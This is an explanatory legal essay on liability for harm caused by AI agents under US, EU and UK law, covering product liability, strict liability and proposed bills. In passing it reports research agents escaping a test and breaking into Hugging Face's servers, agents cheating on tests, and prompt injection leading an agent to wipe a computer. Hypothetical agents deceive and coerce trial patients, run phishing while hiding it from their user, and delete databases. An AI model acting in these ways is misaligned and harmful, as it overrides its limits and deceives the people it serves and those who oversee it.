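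Causation should be easier to prove for an agent than for a chatbot, because when an agent deletes a database, no human decision comes between the software and the damage. When a chatbot encourages someone to commit a crime, the developer can blame the person who committed it. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

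The chatbot cases offer little guidance on what makes an agent defective. A ruling that ChatGPT should not have flattered a suicidal teenager would not settle whether a coding agent needs permission before it deletes files, or how much freedom a business should be able to give it. Cases about moving machines may be more relevant. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury found a driver-assistance system defective in 2025, though nobody doubted that a car is a product.

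### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a social network is usually not liable for a user's defamatory post. An AI company has trouble using this defense because the statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it, and a chatbot writes its own sentences. Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment in *Garcia*. The lawyers who filed *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the Florida State University case, nonetheless argued against a Section 230 defense in their complaint, before OpenAI had raised one, as Rinkerman notes.

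The defense also fails if the claim has nothing to do with publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because Snap could have designed a safer app without changing anything its users posted. A claim over a break-in has even less to do with publishing. Prompt injection is a closer case because an outsider wrote the hidden instruction, but the victim's complaint is that the agent followed it, not that the developer published it.

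The First Amendment limits lawsuits over speech, and Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots said. Judge Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. She relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI system. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The objection is serious for chatbots because people may have an interest in reading something whether or not a human wrote it.

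The free speech defense is much less persuasive when software acts. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. An agent that wipes a server isn't expressing anything, so requiring it to ask first would not suppress a message. The defense will matter more when the harmful act consists of words, as with a defamatory email or the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

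### Models that nobody sold

Product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so it may not have supplied a product. The other agents ran on a commercial model, but without the safeguards that customers would have had. Hugging Face would therefore struggle to show that a product OpenAI sold had harmed it.

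Oddly, a developer could therefore be strictly liable for a carefully tested agent that it sells but not, under product liability law, for a more dangerous one that escapes from its laboratory. The usual reasons for strict product liability explain part of the difference. A seller encourages the public to rely on its product and can include the cost of accidents in the price. But a company can also insure its experiments, and a stranger whose server the agent attacks has no more control over the company's experiments than over its sales.

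Under the third Restatement, a business can commercially distribute a product without selling it, for instance by leasing it or giving away samples to promote its trade. It is unclear whether supplying a model to outside testers counts, as when Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5 for a safety test.

Free open-weight releases raise a similar question, because the developer publishes the numerical values that determine a model's behavior for anyone to download and run. A company that does this to attract customers for its paid services resembles a business handing out free samples, but a university laboratory probably does not. Even a commercial developer could argue that whoever retrained the model or removed its safeguards had created a different product. The claimant could reply that people remove safeguards from open models so often that the developer should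 have expected it.

Even if a company clearly sold the agent, product liability usually excludes pure economic loss, so the victim of a break-in may again need to show that the agent damaged its property.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI systems are products by making them "covered products" under federal law. Developers could be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A claimant alleging a design defect would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to the text on Congress.wiki.

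The proposed AI LEAD Act would put most of the liability on developers. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. They could also ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. These rules would make it easier for victims to find a defendant who can pay, but they seem too lenient toward a business that carelessly gives an ordinary agent far more access than it needs. States could still provide stronger protection.

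It is unclear whether the bill would cover unreleased models. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a developer to include a company that builds an AI system for its own commercial use, which could apply to OpenAI and its research model. But the claimant must show that a safer design was available "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI never sold or distributed that model. A claim for an unreasonably dangerous defect might be more likely to succeed. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes this claim as concerning defects present when the developer deploys the system, and a court could treat an internal test as deployment.

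PolicySoup lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The 2026 break-ins have led to newer proposals. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley promised a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither proposal has become law.

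## Product liability in the European Union from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will treat an AI agent as a product if it reaches the market on or after December 9, 2026. American courts are still deciding whether an agent is one. The directive replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, as they already were for defective physical goods. A family whose agent deletes its photographs, for example, will have a good claim against the developer. The directive gives no claim to a company that loses customer records this way, or to most victims of break-ins like those of 2026.

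### What a claimant must prove

Under Article 10, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Article 5 gives the right to compensation to any "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company, whether or not they bought the product.

Article 4 defines software as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this includes software that customers reach only through the cloud. A developer therefore cannot avoid the directive by arguing that its agent is a service. Information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice falls outside the directive, but that argument is much weaker when an agent deletes files.

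Several companies can be liable for the same agent. Article 8 covers its manufacturer and the maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model. If either is based outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative is liable too. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns.

A business that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. She is responsible for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules. The accounting firm would become a manufacturer only if it substantially modified its agent, for instance by retraining the model to remove its safeguards, and then put it to use. Choosing which folders the agent can open would probably not be enough, because the developer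 should have expected customers to do that.

The directive can also cover some models that were never sold. Under Article 4, someone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer, and a company can put a product "into service" by using it commercially without selling it. A developer that tests an unreleased agent in Dublin could therefore be liable if the agent injures someone. But the first use must take place in the EU, so a test in San Francisco that harms a European is probably outside the directive.

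### Defects in a product that keeps changing

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, although courts ask what the public at large may expect, not what one buyer expected. The claimant does not have to propose a safer design.

The court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of a product's ability to learn after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. Developers will therefore find it hard to defend themselves by showing that they did not expect an agent's behavior.

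Defendants can still argue that the agent was as safe as the public may expect. Nobody knows yet how much error that allows. An agent that occasionally books the wrong train may be safe enough, but one that empties a folder without asking probably isn't. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the first court rulings to clarify which software errors justify compensation.

Safety includes cybersecurity. If a hidden instruction on a web page tricks an agent into wiping someone's computer, the agent's vulnerability to such instructions may be the defect. Under Article 13, the developer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. Under the recitals, it also cannot cure a defect by listing everything that might go wrong.

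The most important change for AI agents may be that manufacturers remain responsible for longer. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defense if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs an agent on its own servers probably keeps control for as long as anyone can use the agent.

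Suppose a developer sells a safe agent in January and replaces its model in March, and the new model sometimes deletes files it was supposed to copy. The developer is liable for the new model's defects. It could also be liable if it learned of a security hole and didn't fix it. A customer who carelessly ignores a safety update may lose some or all of their compensation.

### Getting evidence and proving a defect

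A family is unlikely to know why an agent deleted their photographs. In the United States they could demand the developer's records through discovery, but courts in many European countries have had much narrower powers to order disclosure. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. A claimant could probably get the log of the session in which the photographs disappeared, and perhaps the results of the developer's tests for unwanted deletions, but not every document about how the developer trained the model. The court can order the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a log runs to thousands of lines.

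Article 10 also requires courts to presume a defect in certain situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.

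Another presumption seems designed for AI. If a defect or its causal link to the damage remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, especially for technical or scientific reasons, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it. According to the recitals, a claimant suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

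This helps most in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. It may add little in Ireland, where a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, a developer with good logs could show that the user ordered the deletion.

### Exemptions and disclaimers

Under the state-of-the-art defense in Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the product was under the manufacturer's control.

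A developer would have trouble using this defense for an agent that exceeds its instructions, since developers have published many examples of agents doing so. The developer might argue that no known test could have revealed this model's particular tendency to delete photographs. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how generally the court describes the defect, much as foreseeability does in negligence. The defense also covers only defects that nobody could discover, so it does not cover a known defect that nobody can fix.

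Article 18 lets countries keep existing laws that exclude this defense, but any new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products and justified by the public interest. Finland will continue to exclude the defense, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany keeps the defense except for genetically engineered products.

Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free, open-source agent is exempt, but a company that builds the volunteer's code into a paid product is liable for its defects. Supplying software can be a commercial activity even if the supplier charges no money, and it generally is when users provide personal data in exchange. Januschewsky doubts that a business could rely on the exemption for a free tool on its own website.

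Open-weight models are harder to classify. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. A model may not meet that description if its developer publishes only the weights (the model's numerical values) under a license that restricts their use, even if the developer has no commercial purpose.

Under Article 15, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. If an agent's terms of service capped damages at the subscription price, the cap would not apply to a claim under the directive.

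### Which losses count

Article 6 limits the kinds of damage for which victims can claim:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury, or psychological harm that medicine recognizes | Yes | Article 6(1)(a) |
| Damage to a laptop used for both work and private life | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| Damage to a sole trader's office server | No | Used exclusively for work |
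| Deletion of private files | Yes | Article 6(1)(c) |
| Deletion of files used for both work and private life | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| Money an agent spends without permission | No | Pure economic loss |
| Publication of private messages | No | A leak is not destruction or corruption |

The directive covers damage to property used for both work and private purposes, but not damage to data used for both. If a defective agent made a freelance designer's mixed-use laptop overheat and burn, she could claim for the laptop but not for the files on it that she used for her job. According to the recitals, compensating for professional data might lead to too many lawsuits. That concern is understandable, but the rule gives odd results for people who work from home.

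### A family's photographs and a company's database

Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) illustrates the new rules with an app that wipes a photo library. An agent could cause a similar loss if a family asked it to remove duplicate pictures from a cloud account and it deleted the whole collection. The photographs are private data, so the rules cover this kind of loss. The family could argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction, since nobody expects a request to remove duplicates to destroy the originals, and they could probably prove causation from the agent's log.

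The family may win its case but receive little money. It can recover the cost of restoring the pictures, but if it can download them again free of charge, it may have lost nothing that the directive compensates. If the pictures are gone for good, most of the loss is sentimental, and the directive leaves compensation for such losses to national law. However, the family no longer has to bear the first 500 euros of property damage itself, which Januschewsky notes was previously the rule.

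If a coding agent deletes a company's production database, as happened to PocketOS, the company's claim fails, even though the financial loss may be thousands of times larger and the defect just as obvious. Article 5 gives a right to compensation only to natural persons. A sole trader's claim would also fail, because the data served a professional purpose. Neither could recover the income lost while the database was down, because the directive compensates for financial losses only when they result from damage it covers.

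The exclusion depends on who is harmed and what they lose, so business software can still lead to a claim. If an agent wiped a clinic's medication records and a patient received the wrong drug, the patient could sue the developer for the injury, even though the clinic could not sue for losing the records.

The accounting firm's supplier is in the same position as the company with the deleted database, because it is also a business that lost business records. The same applies to Hugging Face, which is also a company. The agents' copying of private data would not by itself entitle Hugging Face's individual users to claim, though they may have rights under data protection law.

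### Late countries and older agents

A directive does not apply directly between private parties. Each of the 27 member states must first write it into national law, and they had until December 9 to do so. Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Austria had consulted on a draft but, according to Januschewsky, its government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4.

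If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, claimants generally cannot rely on it against a developer. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay. A Spanish family whose photographs disappear in January may therefore have a weaker case than a German one.

National laws may differ from the directive only where it allows them to, but Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the presumption. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

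Agents put on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules at first. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later update may bring an older product under the new rules. The directive's recitals support this for updates that substantially modify the product. Replacing an agent's model with a far more capable one might qualify, but a routine security patch would not.

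### What remains for national fault law

Companies that lose money will have to rely on contracts or on national fault law, which the directive leaves in place. The results will vary by country. French law in principle compensates any damage that someone's fault causes, including financial loss. In Germany, a careless person is generally liable only for harm to protected interests such as health and property, so a company whose data was deleted would have to argue that the deletion damaged its property.

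The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made some of these claims easier to prove. In some cases, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The directive would not have introduced strict liability or changed which losses national law recognizes. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

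A breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, may be a claimant's best evidence. The Act itself gives victims no right to damages, but a breach can support a claim under other laws. Under the product liability directive, breaking a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption that the product was defective if the requirement protects against the damage that occurred. The directive's recitals mention products that lack legally required logging. Under national fault-based liability rules, a breach may be evidence of carelessness. Germany also makes a person liable for breaking a law intended to protect people like the claimant, and its courts will have to decide which parts of the AI Act qualify.

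This will probably help fewer claimants than it might seem. The AI Act's strictest product requirements apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where the typical harms are discrimination and financial loss. The product liability directive does not cover either of these on its own. An agent that tidies photographs is unlikely to be high-risk. Lawmakers have also delayed a core part of the Act, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

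The Act has separate obligations for developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta how they comply. If it found a breach, claimants could use the finding as evidence, although a fine would not compensate them.

In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her argument is reasonable about prevention, but a company such as Hugging Face cannot learn from the Act who will pay for the damage when prevention fails.

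### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. Pinsent Masons describes the Act as applying to physical products, so a claim over an agent supplied online faces an obstacle that the EU has removed. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026 the commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed covering software and AI systems, compensating for deleted data and allowing courts to presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. Its *Product liability* project is open for responses until January 14, 2027, and final recommendations are expected late that year, so Parliament is unlikely to change the law before 2028. Until then, victims in Great Britain will mostly have to prove negligence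 or rely on a contract. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new EU directive by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

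## Strict liability for dangerous activities

If a developer takes reasonable care and its AI agent still escapes and harms someone, the victim has no claim in negligence. Strict liability could make the developer pay anyway. Courts and legislatures already impose it on people who use explosives, build reservoirs or keep tigers, and some legal scholars want to extend it to advanced AI.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

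Blasting is the standard American example. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), contractors building a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite and damaged a garage 125 feet away. The owner did not try to prove that anyone had been careless, and New York's highest court held that he did not have to.

Section 20 of the third Restatement's volume on physical harm applies strict liability to an activity only if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Many state courts still use the second Restatement's six factors, of which common usage is only one.

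Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American tort law already has a framework for deciding who should pay. "Ultrahazardous" is an older name for the category of dangerous activities that carry strict liability. Porcaro places advanced AI in this category because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

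A developer would reply that careful isolation removes most of the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to make the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. Claimants could point out that OpenAI's repairs in July did not stop its agents from escaping again. But OpenAI was also running the test without several of its usual safeguards, so the escape doesn't prove that a careful test would have been highly dangerous.

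Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how a court describes it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and very few people run hacking agents with the safeguards off. But the Restatement's comments treat power lines and gas mains as common even if a single company operates them, because they reach most buildings. A developer could argue that AI agents are becoming just as common. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to get stronger as dangerous capabilities spread. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open Chinese models would match Anthropic's newest hacking model within a year and a half. The doctrine could therefore stop applying as the danger becomes widespread.

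Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a handgun, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. A developer that sells an invoice agent to an accounting firm would probably escape strict liability on this ground. A developer testing its own model has a weaker argument because it is carrying on the activity itself.

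The requirement of physical harm is a bigger problem for most victims of the 2026 break-ins. The Restatement limits physical harm to bodily injury and damage to land or tangible property. Stolen credentials and the cost of an investigation do not count, and corrupted records probably do not either. Hugging Face would therefore lose even if it persuaded a court that hacking tests are abnormally dangerous. A hospital patient would have a much better claim if escaped agents shut down their ventilator.

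The harm must also result from the risk that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their kittens. The Washington Supreme Court rejected strict liability because people regard blasting as dangerous for other reasons, such as flying debris.

### Wild animals and dangerous pets

Like an animal, an AI agent can act on its own and escape control. Owners of tigers and other wild animals are strictly liable for the harm their animals cause. Under the third Restatement, the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind, and those tendencies caused the harm.

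The rule for domestic animals seems to fit better when a developer has already seen its agent misbehave. OpenAI's staff, for example, had seen agents escape before the July attack. But OpenAI could argue that a tendency to cheat on tests was normal for the category, because all leading models have it. The claimant might then do better to compare the whole category to wild animals. That comparison is plausible for a hacking agent without safeguards but not for an agent that sorts invoices.

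English law deals with this difficulty differently. The Animals Act 1971 covers some characteristics that are normal for a species only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), a group of frightened horses bolted from their field onto a main road and hit a car. The House of Lords held their keepers liable without fault because horses do behave this way when they panic. An agent that cheats mainly when it gets an impossible task has a similar tendency.

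In France, the owner or user of an animal is liable for the damage it causes, even if it has strayed or escaped. German law also makes keepers liable without fault, but someone who keeps a domestic animal for their livelihood can avoid liability by proving that they took care. If legislators copied the German rule for AI agents, most businesses could use that defense.

None of these rules covers software directly, so a court would have to extend them by analogy. It would also have to decide who keeps an agent, since the firm that uses it and the developer that runs its model both look somewhat like keepers. (Letting a dangerous animal loose can also be a crime.)

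### *Rylands v. Fletcher* and things that escape

Under English law, someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do damage if it escapes is strictly liable for the natural consequences of its escape. The rule comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a mine that Thomas Fletcher was working. The House of Lords held Rylands liable although he had not been careless himself. The case also influenced the American doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities.

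This sounds like a rule for AI laboratories, but English judges have narrowed it considerably:

- In *Read v J Lyons* (1947), an explosion injured an inspector inside a munitions factory. She lost because nothing had escaped from the premises.
- In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into a water company's borehole. The company lost because nobody could have foreseen that type of damage.
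- In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land. Only someone with an interest in the affected land can sue, and they cannot recover for personal injury.

An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into a company's servers has "escaped" only figuratively. It has not damaged anyone's land, so the victim has no claim under *Rylands*. The rule would not help a farmer sue the developer if an agent seized control of a dam and flooded the farm, because the water would have escaped from the dam and not from the developer's premises. If an outsider had manipulated the agent, the developer could also raise the defense that a stranger caused the escape. English victims will nearly always have a better claim in negligence.

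### Weil's case for including frontier AI

Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants courts to apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI (the most capable models), as they do to blasting or keeping a tiger. He notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That makes it awkward for their companies to argue in court that the activity poses no highly significant risk. Weil accepts that his proposal would significantly extend the doctrine, but thinks it is consistent with its purpose.

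Weil's main argument in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) is that courts in negligence cases seldom ask whether someone should have engaged in an activity at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court would ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he could have used a smaller car. Weil expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the developer used well-established safety techniques.

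Existing safety techniques may not be enough to make very capable models safe. Strict liability would give developers a financial reason to invent better ones. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence does not, because reasonable care requires only established practices. Ramakrishnan's point that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent weakens this argument but does not fully answer it, because a court that may be willing to condemn a reckless release is still unlikely to tell a laboratory which research it should have done.

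### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability is limited because a company can lose no more than it owns. A company that could lose everything in a disaster has no financial reason to care whether the disaster kills one million people or ten million. No company would be held liable for a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would therefore make companies pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. These damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, would apply when an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe. In his example, a company uses an agent to run a clinical trial. The agent struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and the drug makes them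 ill.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, explains his formula for each claimant's share of the punitive damages (S):

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

The figures below come from his clinical-trial example, except for the last two, which are based on the assumption that all the injuries are equally relevant to the risk of disaster.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
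|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm from disasters too large to compensate | 0.2% of $1 trillion = $2 billion |
| CP | This claimant's compensatory damages | $100,000 |
| CT | Total expected harm that is small enough to compensate | 100 patients × $100,000 = $10 million |
| EP | How far reducing this type of injury also reduces the risk of disaster | 1 |
| EA | The average of EP across all the compensable injuries | 1 |

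Each patient has suffered 1% of the compensable harm, so each receives 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

EP and EA are elasticities. If precautions that halved this type of injury would also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose the agent deceived 50 of the patients and injured the other 50 through a simple arithmetic mistake. Deception is more worrying, so EP might be 1 for the deceived patients and 0.2 for the others, an average of 0.6. Each deceived patient would then receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million, still a total of $2 billion.

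Without the weighting, a company might prevent the embarrassing small accidents and do nothing about the larger danger. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this is a real problem and relies on the elasticities to reduce it.

The example also makes the injuries look certain, since it uses the harm the patients actually suffered as the expected harm. If there had been only a one-in-ten chance of those injuries when the company deployed the agent, CT would be $1 million, and the formula would give each patient $200 million. The company would pay $20 billion in one case out of ten, an average of $2 billion, but few companies could pay $20 billion. Weil recognizes a version of this limit. He calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten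 times that loss if there are ten.

Estimating N would be very hard. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to do so. Jurors would then decide what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when it trained or deployed the system. He replies to skeptics that regulators also have to estimate these risks, and that jurors would at least know how one system had failed. This is fair, but a jury's rough estimate could bankrupt a company, whereas a regulator's might lead to an extra test.

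Existing law is another obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil would need them to drop that requirement. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages will satisfy due process, and the ratio in his example is 200 to 1. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) gives him some support, since the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case.

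A claimant must also win an ordinary claim before receiving punitive damages. If Hugging Face cannot recover its financial losses, it cannot receive punitive damages under the formula, however alarming the near miss was.

### Innovation, small developers and bankruptcy

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, supported a federal moratorium on many state AI rules. According to Weil, Frazier argues that differing state liability rules would slow innovation and hurt smaller developers, that norms for AI are still forming, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently.

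Weil replies that disagreement about AI's dangers is a reason to prefer liability, because lawmakers do not have to agree on the size of a risk before making companies pay for actual injuries. A court applying strict liability also does not have to decide what precautions were reasonable. States could still disagree about who counts as a developer and which losses to compensate, so his claim that this approach entirely avoids the problem of differing state rules is too strong. His reply is also weaker for small developers. They would have no additional rules to follow, but a single large judgment could close them down, and insurers may charge them more than they can afford.

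Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that strict liability would make developers hold back useful products. A general-purpose model may bring enormous benefits to people who never pay its developer, so the developer could have to pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft. Such a rule might also lead a developer to make a medical chatbot refuse to discuss safe doses because a few users could misuse the answer.

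Weil would deal with this by subsidizing the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, since a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for blocking a particular answer. His argument seems right for misuse, where harmful and useful requests can look the same, but it is less persuasive for an agent that breaks into a stranger's server, because the public loses very little when developers prevent that. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drafted strict liability rule for clear malfunctions would mostly avoid his objection, though he thinks negligence law could achieve nearly the same result.

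If strict liability applies only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, courts must decide which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably would qualify. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, would qualify too, since the same skill helps defenders repair their systems. He thinks courts could decide only by weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.

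He also argues that strict liability can work worse than negligence when a company might go bankrupt. In one of his examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and its model could cause $200 billion of damage. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus developer's expected loss | Cost plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
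| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the developer will choose the basic one, because it cannot lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced program if it expected a court to accept that as reasonable care, since it would spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. But Learned Hand's formula would require the comprehensive program, because it prevents another $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million. A developer that expected courts to apply the formula would again choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy. In this example, negligence therefore improves on strict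 liability only if courts require less care than the formula does.

### Bills that would impose liability by statute

Legislatures could avoid most of the doctrinal obstacles by writing a new rule. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three legal changes to hold AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. To address catastrophic risks, he had earlier proposed punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends wider punitive damages, along with strict liability for some AI harms.

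On systems' conduct, Weil had helped design SB 358, a Rhode Island bill. He illustrates it with a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and hides this from the user. Under the bill, the victims could recover from the developer by proving two things:

- The agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it.
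- Neither the user nor any company that modified the agent intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

If a tort requires a mental state such as intent, the court would infer it from the agent's behavior, as it would from a person's, and the developer could try to rebut the inference. The bill would thus get around the rule that software cannot commit a tort. It would help the accounting firm's supplier at first, but as the public reads about more break-ins by agents, a developer could more easily argue that the firm should have foreseen one. The supplier would then have to sue the firm for negligence.

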